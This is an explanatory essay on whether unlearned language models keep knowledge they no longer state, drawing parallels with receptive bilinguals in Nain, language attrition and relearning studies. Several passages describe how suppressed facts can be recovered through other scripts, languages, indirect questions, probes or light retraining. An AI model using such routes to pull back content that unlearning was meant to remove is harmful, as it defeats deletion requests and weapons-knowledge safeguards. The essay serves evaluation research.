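# Whether a language model still understands what it has been trained never to say

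## What it means for a model to know something it never says

Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a language model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Developers use it when someone asks a company to delete their personal details, or when a model can answer questions that would help an attacker build a weapon. After such training, the model usually stops giving the answers. The knowledge behind them may be gone, or it may only have stopped reaching the output, in which case a different prompt, another language or a little more training could bring the answers back. A model that kept the knowledge in this way would resemble a receptive bilingual, who understands a language but speaks it little or not at all.

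### One set of weights for reading and writing

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. To write, the model picks a token from its own predictions, adds it to the text and repeats.

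A language model uses the same weights to read a question and to write an answer. The question passes through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's internal states, and the final layer converts them into probabilities for the next token. There is no separate component for writing that a developer could remove while leaving the model able to read.

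A model can still have one of these two abilities without the other, so they need separate names. Expression is stating a piece of knowledge in the output, as people do when they speak. Comprehension is using a piece of knowledge when it appears in the input. A model can show comprehension through correct answers, recognition or internal states without stating the knowledge. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found a related gap in models that had not undergone unlearning. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a set of facts in English only. When they asked about those facts in German and let the model reply in German, it scored 11%. When they asked in German but told the model to reply in English, the score rose by 61 points. The model could often retrieve the facts from a German question but usually failed to put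 the answer into German.

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, which means training it further after pretraining on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can add new facts, and it can also teach a model to refuse a request or to reply "I don't know" to a question it could answer. Unlearning uses the same kind of training but aims to remove something the model has learned. The examples a model is meant to unlearn are called the forget set, and those it should keep are called the retain set.

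The strictest definition of success compares the result with a reference model, which is trained in the same way but without the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures whose result is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from that model. A reference model for a large system is usually too expensive to build, which is why unlearning methods exist. A developer also can't look up a fact in the weights and erase it because, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a model does not store training examples as a database stores entries. They add that even retraining guarantees less than people expect, since a model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still generalise from its other training data and produce something that looks like him.

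Removal is a change that leaves knowledge no easier to recover than from a model that never had it. Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge but leaves the knowledge recoverable. Both terms describe results here, whereas Bogen and colleagues use them for goals, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by what their designers intend. Intention is a poor guide to the result. For example, Xiang and colleagues applied gradient ascent, a method usually meant to remove knowledge, and could partly reverse its effect without further training.

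### One invented author

Real facts are hard to use in tests because nobody knows how often, or in how many forms, a given fact appeared in pretraining. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 200 fictitious authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote their profiles from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, with 20 question-answer pairs for each author. A model can have learned about these authors only from those 4,000 pairs.

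One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro, one of the authors, mostly writes in. The answer is historical fiction. Before fine-tuning, a model can only guess. Fine-tuning shows it the question and raises the probability of the tokens in the answer. Only the answer's tokens count towards the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. After five passes through the data, Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, reproduced the answers almost word for word. Its score on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with the correct wording, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. Much of the initial 0.36 probably doesn't reflect knowledge, because the correct answers are full sentences that repeat the question, and a model can get some overlap by repeating it too.

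Suppose Montenegro is in the forget set, which in TOFU holds 2, 10 or 20 authors. A developer runs an unlearning method on the fine-tuned model. The developer also fine-tunes a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on the retain set alone to produce the reference model, which has been trained on TOFU answers about other authors but never on anything about Montenegro.

To compare the unlearned model with the reference model, Maini and colleagues use a reworded true answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five false ones built on the same template, such as one naming romance. They divide the average probability a model assigns to the false answers by the probability it assigns to the true one, after adjusting each for length. A model that still holds the fact gives a low ratio even if it no longer produces the original sentence. The benchmark calculates this "truth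 ratio" for every question in the forget set and compares the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test cannot distinguish the unlearned model from the reference model.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached that threshold when the forget set covered two authors. With larger forget sets, some models reached it, but only by becoming useless. When asked about another author's future plans, one model began a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

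### How the main methods work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It shifts the model's weights to make the answers to questions in the forget set less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the push continues at full strength even after an answer has become improbable, so the model keeps drifting from its starting point and eventually produces gibberish. Most versions therefore add a second term that rewards correct answers on the retain set.

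Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation (NPO) as a repair. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and trains it to favour the preferred one. NPO keeps only the rejected response, here the answer to be forgotten. Training lowers the answer's probability, but pushes less hard as that probability falls further below its value before unlearning. Combined with a retain term, NPO tends to leave a model that writes fluent sentences of the right shape with the wrong content, so it might now say that Montenegro writes romance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 20 authors, this combination was the only method that passed the TOFU test while leaving the model largely usable.

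Training a model to prefer "I don't know" supplies the missing preferred response. Xiang and colleagues paired each true answer with a polite statement of ignorance and trained the model to prefer the latter. Maini and colleagues used a simpler method, replacing the true answers with variants of "I do not know the answer" and fine-tuning on those. Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained this way can also claim ignorance when asked common-sense questions. Claiming ignorance also differs from what a reference model does. A model that had learned the TOFU format but had no training data about Montenegro would most likely guess a genre.

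Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model's internal states directly, instead of its answers. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how the developer picks a random direction in advance and trains the model so that its states on forget-set text move towards a fixed point in that direction. A second loss term keeps its states on retain-set text close to those of the original model. When a question is about forget-set material, later layers then receive something close to noise instead of the question's content. Yoon and colleagues classify this as obfuscation, which they distinguish from lowering the probability of the answer, as gradient ascent and NPO do, and from training the model to reply "I don't know".

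None of the four methods has a training objective that compares the model with a reference model that had not seen the data, so any match between the two is a by-product.

### From free statement to absence

After unlearning, the model's knowledge of Montenegro's genre can be in one of five conditions, which the table lists from most to least accessible. A route is one way of reaching a fact, defined by the language and wording of the question and the language of the answer.

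| Outcome | Observation that separates it from the next outcome |
|---|---|
| The fact is stated freely | Some wordings or languages no longer bring out the answer |
| Stated only by some routes | No route that testers try brings out the answer |
| Recognised but not stated | Choices among decoys, indirect questions and internal states all look as they do for facts the model never learned |
| Not recognised but relearned faster | Retraining takes the unlearned model as long as it takes the reference model |
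| Gone | (none) |

A model can seem to have forgotten a fact when a question is written one way, yet still answer correctly when it is written another way. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used Hindi questions written in Latin letters to train a model to unlearn facts about TOFU authors. For one question about an author's genre, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was written in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

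It is harder to show that a model recognizes something it never states. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that had unlearned real people, including Elon Musk. In a Qwen reasoning model, unlearning made the direct answers extremely improbable, but accuracy on the benchmark's indirect questions stayed between 58% and 69%. This is not a pure case of unstated knowledge, because the model still expressed some of what it knew in its written reasoning, which identified the target most of the time.

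*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closer to isolating recognition. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and used their internal states to identify which option stood out as correct. When models were instructed to answer wrongly, this method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% for questions the models could not answer and 25% for guessing among four options. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, its accuracy fell to the level for questions the models could not answer. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can still restore some of the lost knowledge. If it does so faster than in a reference model, the right description is "not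 recognised but relearned faster".

The comparison with the reference model matters most at that last step, because any competent model learns a new fact about an author quickly. Quick relearning suggests that some knowledge survived only if it takes less training than learning the fact for the first time, a reduction known as savings.

Silence on the original question is compatible with every row of the table except the first because, as Dingeto points out, a model that hides an answer and a model that never had one can produce the same wrong output. Trained refusals make the two harder to tell apart, since "I don't know" is the same string of tokens whether or not the model has the answer. Silence can even be evidence that the knowledge was not removed. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the data may still give partly correct answers by guessing or inferring, so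 a model that refuses every question and scores zero does not behave like a retrained one.

"Gone" in the bottom row means that every test so far has failed to find the fact, but a new test may still find it. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) recommend three increasingly difficult levels of testing: the original questions, versions that change the form but keep the meaning, and deliberate attempts at recovery, including retraining. They concede that passing all three would not certify deletion. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey with similar levels, describes equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten as an open challenge.

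### Putting a number on what remains

Skow and colleagues measure how much of a fact is left on a given route with a quantity they call residual access:

R = (p_unlearned − p_reference) / (p_original − p_reference)

Here p is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. The tester feeds in the correct answer token by token and records the probability the model assigns to each token, then adjusts for the answer's length. So p can be measured even for an answer the model would never produce unprompted.

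Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.90, the reference model gives it 0.10, and the unlearned model gives it 0.18. The fine-tuned model's advantage over the reference model is 0.80 and the unlearned model's is 0.08, so R is 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10, meaning a tenth of the original advantage remains. More than half of the 0.18 is probability that a model with no knowledge of Montenegro would assign anyway, so without the reference model, a reader might mistake the full 0.18 for the amount left over.

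An R of 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing on that route, and an R of 0 means that the unlearned model matches the reference model. R can also be negative. For a variant of gradient ascent with a retain term, average removal across routes where question and answer were in the same language was 110.5%, an R of about −0.1. A negative R is no better than zero, because a model that assigns the true answer a lower probability than the reference model does has learned to avoid that answer, and the avoidance is itself a trace of the data.

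R is limited because it describes one route at a time, and an average over many routes can hide one that stayed open. It is also unstable when the original model barely knew the fact. If p was 0.12 before unlearning and 0.10 in the reference model, a change of 0.01 in p changes R by 0.5. Nor does R measure how an answer ranks against the alternatives. Maini and colleagues note that a correct answer can lose probability and still be the most likely one, in which case the model keeps giving it. Most importantly, R measures how readily a model produces an answer, so a model thoroughly trained to refuse could score near zero and still pick the right genre from a list.

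### Measuring comprehension without speech

Multiple-choice questions do not fully solve the problem, because choosing option B is also an output. Choosing a letter demands less of a model than composing a sentence, but refusal training can spread to letters too. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model understands something more easily than they can show that it doesn't.

The alternative is to read the internal states, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out a particular piece of information. A probe avoids the refusal, but the information it finds may be present in the states without the model using it. Dingeto tested for this by adding the "recognition" pattern to the states for a wrong option. Google's Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random patterns of the same size. So the pattern does influence answers, though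 in most trials it was not enough to change them. Failing to find anything is even weaker evidence, because another probe might succeed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues, contrary to what Dingeto's result suggests, that existing methods suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden states.

A gap between a model's internal states and its outputs does not prove that unlearning caused the gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as present when some method of scoring answers from a model's internal states ranks them more accurately than any method of scoring them from its outputs. Across three models, internal scoring found on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than external scoring. A gap in an unlearned model is therefore evidence of suppression only if it is larger than the gap before unlearning or the gap in a reference model.

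Researchers have not agreed on which of these readings counts as knowledge. *Beyond Questions* (2026) uses the word for what a model's outputs display and describes that as one option among several. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a work of philosophy, finds no accepted conditions for attributing knowledge to a language model and proposes a candidate, tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Testers can study unlearning without settling much of this dispute, because they apply the same measurement to the unlearned model and the reference model, whatever they choose to measure. A difference between the two results shows that the forget set has left something behind in the unlearned model.

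## People who understand a language they do not speak

Many children of immigrants follow what their parents say in the family language but answer in the language of the country they live in. The same happens in indigenous communities where a majority language has taken over. These people are called receptive bilinguals, and they are the closest human counterpart to a model that keeps knowledge it doesn't state. Researchers can test a receptive bilingual's comprehension by playing a sentence in the language the person doesn't speak and asking about it in the language the person does.

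For a long time, few researchers tested how well people understand a language they do not speak. Those who defined receptive bilingualism assumed that these people understood the language, and those who studied dying languages mentioned them without testing what they knew. The most detailed tests are in *Comprehension of Labrador Inuttitut functional morphology by receptive bilinguals* (Sherkina-Lieber, 2011), a doctoral thesis on an Inuit community in northern Canada.

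### How people come to understand without speaking

Some people understand a language only because it resembles one they already speak. A Swede can follow a fair amount of Norwegian, and a Russian speaker some Ukrainian, without having learned either. Some have heard the other language before, which helps them match its sounds to those of their own, while others are hearing it for the first time. Sherkina-Lieber distinguishes both groups from people who acquired the language itself, since a Swede listening to Norwegian relies on Swedish. Those who acquired it may have learned it later in life, as a second or foreign language, or grown up with it as a heritage language, one they heard in the family but never fully mastered.

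Heritage receptive bilinguals also differ in whether they ever spoke the language. In Labrador, five of the 17 people in Sherkina-Lieber's main group said they had been fluent in Inuttitut as children and lost the ability during their school years, after English entered their lives. Nine said they had never spoken it fluently. Almost all of these were childhood overhearers, whose parents addressed them in English while older relatives spoke Inuttitut around them.

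A model that has undergone unlearning stated the facts before the extra training, so it resembles a person who once spoke the language. Someone who has only ever listened to the language is more like a model that learned a fact in English and never learned to express it in German.

### The people of Nain and what they could say

Inuttitut is the Labrador dialect of Inuktitut. English became the only language of instruction in local schools in the early 1950s, and today mostly older people speak Inuttitut fluently. In the summer of 2008, Sherkina-Lieber tested 28 people in the town of Nain. Eight were fluent in both Inuttitut and English (average age 55). The other 20 said they understood Inuttitut but did not speak it, and she analysed them as two separate groups. The 17 people in the high-comprehension group (average age 42) estimated that they understood at least 70% of what they heard,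 and the three in the low-comprehension group (average age 25) estimated that they understood about a quarter.

None of the 20 was completely silent. When asked to describe four pictures of a boy playing in the snow, the fluent speakers produced an average of 24 words, the high-comprehension group 10 and the low-comprehension group 4. In the high-comprehension group, about a third of the words contained an error, and some people filled gaps with English, as in "he is situgak-ing" for "he's sliding".

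Their comprehension was much better. After listening to two stories in Inuttitut, the high-comprehension group retold them in English and recalled 44% and 52% of the details on Sherkina-Lieber's checklist. Fluent speakers recalled 52% and 53%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The high-comprehension group also translated 85% of a list of 97 common words into English, compared with 95% for fluent speakers and 45% for the low-comprehension group.

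One task tested whether people could understand and say the same words. Inuttitut builds long words from many morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning, so a single word can mean "I don't really like going to school". Sherkina-Lieber played ten such words and asked people to repeat them. The fluent speakers repeated an average of 6.6 words correctly, and the high-comprehension group 1.6. Yet 13 of the 17 people in that group gave an exact or detailed English translation of at least one word they had just failed to repeat, and hearing the word again did not help them say it.

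### Understanding the grammar

A listener could follow a story by recognising the main words and guessing the rest. To find out whether receptive bilinguals also understood the grammar, Sherkina-Lieber wrote stories of one or two sentences in which only a suffix gave the answer to a question. In one, Mary knows a good place for berry-picking and has picked a lot of berries. The suffix on the verb shows that she picked them earlier the same day. Participants heard the story in Inuttitut and were then asked in English whether Mary picked berries today or on some other day.

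Other stories tested whether participants could tell past events from future ones. Two sets tested aspect, which shows whether someone usually does something or is doing it now, and whether an action is ongoing or finished. A last set tested agreement, the part of the verb ending that identifies who did something and to whom. For example, after "My father and me saw a caribou", the ending of the next verb shows that the father, not the speaker, shot it.

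The participants also heard 28 pairs of sentences and said whether either sentence was ungrammatical and, if so, which. In 20 of the pairs, one sentence contained an error. *Grammar without speech production* (Sherkina-Lieber, Perez-Leroux and Johns, 2011) reports the results of this task, which also appear in the thesis, so the two works count as one body of evidence.

The table gives the average share of correct answers, with the score that guessing would produce.

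| Test | Fluent speakers (8) | High comprehension (17) | Low comprehension (3) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past or future | 89% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Same day or another day | 89% | 65% | 47% | 50% |
| Usually or now | 87% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Still going on or finished | 78% | 79% | 53% | 50% |
| Who did what to whom | 84% | 76% | 33% | 25% |
| Finding the ungrammatical sentence | 94% | 73% | 49% | 33% |

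Sherkina-Lieber found no significant difference between the high-comprehension group and the fluent speakers on past versus future, both kinds of aspect, or agreement. With groups this small, a modest difference could easily go undetected, and the high-comprehension average is lower in three of those four rows. The individual scores are more convincing. On past versus future, for instance, ten of the 17 performed just as the fluent speakers did.

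The high-comprehension group clearly fell short on remoteness, the distinction between the same day and another day. Only three of the 17 scored at least 80% with each of the four tense suffixes, and seven showed no sign of knowing the distinction. A listener who doesn't know it treats the two past suffixes as equivalent. Some participants said they had never known that the suffixes carried this information and didn't see why anyone was asking.

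The low-comprehension group showed no knowledge of any suffix in the story tests. They mostly answered "now" whether or not a verb carried the suffix for habitual action, so they were correct 14% of the time when it did and 76% of the time when it did not.

A similar bias affected their grammar judgments. When one sentence in a pair lacked a noun ending it needed, the low-comprehension group picked out the faulty sentence 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the high-comprehension group. When the error was an ending that should not have been there, the low-comprehension group's score fell to 17%. Two of its three members were accepting whichever sentence had the ending. Without the second kind of pair, this habit would have looked like knowledge of the rule. The group did reliably notice one error, a verb with its agreement ending before the tense suffix instead of after it (92%, compared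 with 84% for the high-comprehension group and 97% for the fluent speakers).

Sherkina-Lieber also used the fluent speakers to check the tests. In another set of agreement stories, where the verb ending identified only the subject, the fluent speakers got just 48% right. Sherkina-Lieber excluded that set because a receptive bilingual's mistakes mean little on questions that fluent speakers also get wrong.

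### Why they do not speak

Sherkina-Lieber traces receptive bilinguals' difficulty with speaking to gaps in their grammar. They often know that a word needs an ending in a certain position but are not sure which one. A listener can usually make up for this from context, but a speaker has to choose an ending, and an Inuttitut verb has more than 500 that combine person, number and mood. On this account, the difficulty arises because speaking requires more complete knowledge than listening, not because anything blocks speech.

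If that were the whole explanation, people who understood the grammar better would also have spoken in longer and more complex sentences. But within the high-comprehension group, the correlation between scores on the suffix stories and average sentence length was only 0.04. Sherkina-Lieber suggests that people may use their grammatical knowledge differently when they listen and when they speak. However, the measure of speech was crude because it came from descriptions of about ten words each, and noise could have hidden a real relationship.

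Fourteen of the 17 participants gave difficulty in putting words together as a reason for not speaking, and ten mentioned how fluent speakers react to mistakes. One recalled deciding, at about six years old, never to speak Inuttitut again after the whole family laughed at a wrong word. Some had also attended schools where teachers punished children for using the language, sometimes physically. These experiences are the closest parallel in Nain to training that penalises an answer. They can't be enough on their own to cause silence, because all but one of the fluent speakers went to school under the same regime. Most of the fluent speakers had spoken only Inuttitut until they started school, so they knew the language better by the time anyone discouraged them from using it.

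### The activation threshold hypothesis

The neurolinguist Paradis offers a more general explanation, the activation threshold hypothesis, in *What bilingual aphasia tells us about language processing in the unilingual brain*. It holds that the brain can use a word or grammatical form only when enough impulses reach that item, and the number required is the item's threshold. Each use lowers the threshold, so the next use takes fewer impulses. The threshold then gradually rises until the item is stimulated again. Attrition, the partial or total loss of a language as another becomes dominant, results from a long lack of stimulation.

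Understanding a word needs fewer impulses than saying it, probably because hearing the word supplies some of them, while a speaker has to generate them all internally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person can generate six impulses unaided and that hearing the word adds four. If the threshold is five, the person can both say the word and understand it. After years of disuse the threshold reaches eight, and the person understands the word but can't say it. At 12 the person can do neither and would look exactly like someone who had never learned the word, although it is still stored.

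Paradis developed the idea from patients with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some bilingual patients could speak French but not Arabic on one day, and Arabic but not French on the next. If the damage had destroyed their Arabic, it could not have come back overnight. The French neurologist Albert Pitres had proposed in 1895 that an injury can temporarily or permanently inhibit a language without destroying it. These cases are good evidence that a person can lose the use of a language and still have it. They are weaker evidence about healthy people who stop using a language, because brain damage caused the patients' loss.

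Studies of healthy emigrants fit the predicted order of loss. Sherkina-Lieber describes work by Madeleine Hulsen with Dutch emigrants in New Zealand, who were worse than fluent speakers at naming pictures in Dutch but just as good at matching Dutch words to pictures. A study of Dutch people who had moved to France after the age of 17 found signs of attrition in their conversation but none in their judgments of grammar.

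### Objections and a rival explanation

Stringer (2026), in *Second Language Attrition*, a survey of the field, doubts that Paradis's hypothesis works as a general account. If disuse makes words unavailable, people should lose the words they haven't used for years, yet they keep some words from childhood or a period abroad. His more serious objection concerns grammar and pronunciation. Paradis's mechanism suits vocabulary, which depends largely on declarative memory, the store of things a person can consciously recall. Grammar and pronunciation depend on procedural memory, which underlies skills, and Stringer argues that they seem fairly well protected from the effects of frequency of use. Researchers disagree about this, since those who regard grammar as a skill expect frequency to matter. Stringer calls the evidence on the hypothesis equivocal for first languages, and nobody has yet studied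 it systematically for second languages.

The results from Nain also raise difficulties for the hypothesis. Ten of the 17 people in the high-comprehension group heard Inuttitut at least two or three times a week, and ordinary conversation is full of tense suffixes. Hearing them that often should have kept the suffixes available for comprehension, but most of the group could not use them to tell one day from another. In the repetition task, people translated words accurately but still couldn't repeat them, even though understanding a word activates it and should make it easier to say a moment later. Paradis could reply that one activation lowers a threshold only a little, or that a long Inuttitut word is a sequence of many items, each with its own threshold.

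The main rival explanation is that speakers gradually carry patterns from their dominant language into the weaker one, and that disuse does no harm by itself. The same process makes beginners carry habits from their first language into a second. Stringer cites Ayşe Gürel's comparison of English speakers learning Turkish in Istanbul with Turkish speakers losing their Turkish in North America. Both groups made the same pattern of errors in linking pronouns to the people they refer to.

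Influence from English would explain the trouble with remoteness, because English has no verb endings that separate earlier today from last week. It explains the other results less well, because English verbs don't agree with their objects either, and English handles aspect differently, yet the high-comprehension group did well on both. Sherkina-Lieber suggests that remoteness may instead be harder because it is a refinement of the more basic distinction between past and future. Her data don't show which explanation is right.

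An older proposal, the regression hypothesis, is that people lose a language in the reverse of the order they learned it. Stringer reports mixed evidence and notes that many of the supporting studies had very few participants or did not measure their ability before the loss. Even a perfect reversal would not explain why early learning lasts. It may last because people used the earliest words and forms most often.

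These accounts disagree about what remains in a person who no longer speaks a language. If Paradis is right, the old knowledge is intact and needs only stimulation. If the dominant language has reshaped the weaker one, part of the old knowledge has changed, and a person who started speaking the language again would speak it somewhat differently than before. Stringer's definition of "attrition" covers both dormant knowledge and lost knowledge, so the term does not settle the disagreement. He and Kathleen Bardovi-Harlig have argued for distinguishing temporary effects from lasting loss, which a person can repair only by acquiring the language again. This distinction is close to the one between suppressing knowledge in a model and removing it.

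### Using one language to inhibit another

Receptive bilinguals stop speaking a language gradually, over years, for reasons researchers don't control. A few experiments come closer to trained silence, because they test whether using one language makes another harder to retrieve. In *Inhibiting Your Native Language*, Levy, McVeigh and colleagues (2007) asked English-speaking students of Spanish to name pictures in Spanish, some of them many times. The students then had to produce the English words for the same objects from a rhyming cue, and they did worse on the words for the pictures they had named most often in Spanish. They showed no such impairment when the cue was related in meaning instead of sound. Levy and colleagues concluded that speaking Spanish had inhibited the sound of the English word and left its meaning accessible.

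That pattern would be a small laboratory version of receptive bilingualism, but the result has not proved robust. In *Is Retrieval-Induced Forgetting Behind the Bilingual Disadvantage in Word Production?* (2012), Runnqvist and Costa repeated the procedure with speakers at different levels of proficiency and did not find the impairment.

Linck, Kroll and Sunderman (2009), in *Losing Access to the Native Language While Immersed in a Second Language*, studied a more natural kind of inhibition. They compared American students in Spain with students learning Spanish in a classroom at home. When asked to list members of a category in English, the students in Spain produced fewer words. In a second task, students decided whether an English word was the correct translation of a Spanish one. English words that only looked like the Spanish word distracted the classroom learners, but not the students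 in Spain. Linck and colleagues took both results as signs that immersion had inhibited English. The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so earlier differences between them may account for part of the effect.

None of these experiments tested whether comprehension was unaffected. Levy and colleagues measured only whether people could produce a word. Linck and colleagues' translation task involved comprehension, but it measured how much English interfered while students were reading Spanish. Participants in both studies were native English speakers, who presumably still understood the English words. If using one language does inhibit another, the effect in these studies was a slight and probably temporary difficulty in finding words, much milder than the near-silence of receptive bilinguals in Nain.

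### Silence from disuse or from incomplete learning

People in Nain joined the study through posters, word of mouth or referrals from fluent speakers, so they were not a random sample. Those who were ashamed of their Inuttitut, or who understood less than their neighbours assumed, had good reason to stay away. Sherkina-Lieber also grouped participants by their own assessments, which were a poor guide to how well they spoke. The one receptive bilingual who claimed to speak in full sentences scored below the group average on every measure of the picture descriptions.

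A more serious limitation is that nobody tested these people as children. When an adult does not know a remoteness suffix, researchers cannot tell whether that person lost it or never learned it. Five people remembered having been fluent, but remembering that they spoke easily at the age of five does not show which suffixes they had mastered. The fluent speakers are an imperfect substitute for a record of earlier ability, because they were 13 years older on average and most had grown up in homes where Inuttitut was the main or only language. Calculating residual access calls for two scores, one from before the loss and one from a group that never knew the language. Testers can measure both with a model, but the human studies have neither and must use the guessing rate in place of the second.

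People can understand a language better than they speak it without having lost any of it. Keller, Troesch and Grob (2015), in *A large receptive–expressive gap in bilingual children*, tested 406 children aged three and a half who were learning German as a second language and spoke 46 different first languages. The children's comprehension of German was ahead of their speech by as much as one standard deviation, and the size of the gap was related to how much contact they had with German. Their speech was limited because they were still learning the language, and some adults in Nain may have stopped at a similar stage.

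The best human parallel to an unlearned model would be someone who mastered a first language, stopped speaking it as an adult and still understood it. Paradis's hypothesis allows for such people. Emigrants find it harder to speak a language they have neglected, but Sherkina-Lieber knew of no reports of anyone who switched languages as an adult and could then only understand the first.

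## Relearning a lost language, in people and in neural networks

Teaching a language again to someone who can no longer speak or understand it can show whether any of it is left, even though tests of speaking and listening can't. Someone who still has part of the language stored should learn it faster than a beginner. Psychologists have used relearning this way for more than a century, and the same test works on a neural network.

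### Measuring memory by relearning

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the method in 1885, with himself as the only subject. He repeated lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned the same lists again. Relearning usually took less effort, even when he could no longer recite a list. He expressed the reduction as a share of the original effort:

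savings = (effort to learn − effort to relearn) / effort to learn

Suppose someone needs 20 readings to learn a list. A month later they remember none of it, but they relearn it in 15 readings. The savings are (20 − 15) / 20 = 25%. If the savings are zero, relearning took as long as learning did, and the method detects no memory of the list.

The formula is valid only if the learner is otherwise the same on both occasions. Someone who has practised on many lists may learn any list faster, and that improvement would show up in the formula as memory. The formula can't be used for a childhood language, because an adult of 20 doesn't learn as a toddler does and nobody recorded how much effort the toddler needed. Some researchers therefore compare how easily the same person learns forgotten words and new ones. Others compare people who once knew the language with people who never did. Those who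 never knew it serve the same purpose as the reference model in unlearning.

Most vocabulary studies mix forgotten words with new ones. Stringer describes work by Lynne Hansen and colleagues (2002) with missionaries who had returned to the United States from Japan and South Korea. The missionaries relearned words they had once known more easily than they learned new ones, but this advantage shrank gradually with time since their return. Age may explain some of the decline, because people who came back long ago also tend to be older. Kees de Bot and colleagues (2004) found that university students did better on foreign words they had known and forgotten than on entirely new ones.

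These people had learned a second language and later neglected it. There is much less evidence about words from a first language lost in childhood. In *Traces of Memory for a Lost Childhood Language*, Isurin and Seidel (2015) studied a woman they call TJ. Her adoptive family took her in at the age of three, and she did not know which language she had spoken before. They taught her words that a three-year-old speaker of that language would probably have known, along with words she would not have known. In delayed tests, TJ showed better savings for the words she would probably have known. A comparison group showed no such difference, so those words were not just easier to learn. But TJ is one person, and Isurin and Seidel had to estimate which words she once knew.

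### Adoptees who lost their first language

Children adopted from abroad usually lose their first language quickly and grow up speaking the new one much as their classmates do. Because their contact with the old language stops on a known date, they are a cleaner test of whether any of it survives than people who still hear the family language at home. The studies disagree about whether any does.

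Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) found no trace of Korean in adults who had been adopted from Korea into French families between the ages of three and eight, old enough to have spoken Korean for years. Oh, Au and Jun (2010), in *Early childhood language memory in the speech perception of international adoptees*, report that these adults were no better than other French people at picking out Korean sentences, recognising Korean words or detecting fragments of Korean speech. Their brain scans showed the same response to Korean as to Polish, which they had never learned.

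Lara Pierce and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in children who had moved from China to Quebec at an average age of about 13 months. Chinese uses tones, patterns of pitch that distinguish one word from another. About 12 years after their last contact with Chinese, the children's brains responded to these tones as the brains of Chinese-French bilingual children did. Stringer points out that nothing in the French sound system competes with tone, which may be why learning French had not erased it. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* reports a similar finding from Sweden, based on the brain's electrical response to a change in a series of sounds. Adoptees who had left China at about 18 months, and had since gone more than 15 years with almost no Chinese, responded more strongly to a change of Mandarin tone than to a change of Swedish vowel.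 Native Chinese speakers showed the same pattern, but native Swedes did not.

A brain response, like a probe's result, shows that early experience left a difference but not that the person can use it. The difference may not be a memory of the language. In *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015) scanned adoptees from China while they did a memory task with French sounds. The adoptees performed as well as children who had only ever spoken French, but they also used brain regions involved in cognitive control, as did Chinese-speaking children who had learned French. The adoptees' first language had apparently changed how they processed French.

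Training experiments test whether people can use what is left of a lost language. In *Childhood Language Memory in Adult Heritage Language (Re)Learners*, Oh, Au and colleagues describe one by Singh and colleagues (2011) with children of about 12 who had moved from India to the United States between the ages of six months and five years. At first they were no better than other American children at telling apart two Hindi consonants that English speakers tend to confuse. After 64 practice trials with feedback, they had improved significantly and the other children had not. Researchers would have concluded from the first test alone that nothing was left.

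Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009), in *Preserved Implicit Knowledge of a Forgotten Childhood Language*, trained native English speakers who had heard Hindi or Zulu as children while living abroad but had no conscious memory of the language. Those under 40 relearned difficult sound contrasts, while young people without the childhood exposure learned nothing from the same training. Participants over 40 also showed no relearning. Their traces of the language may have faded, or people of that age may respond less to this kind of practice.

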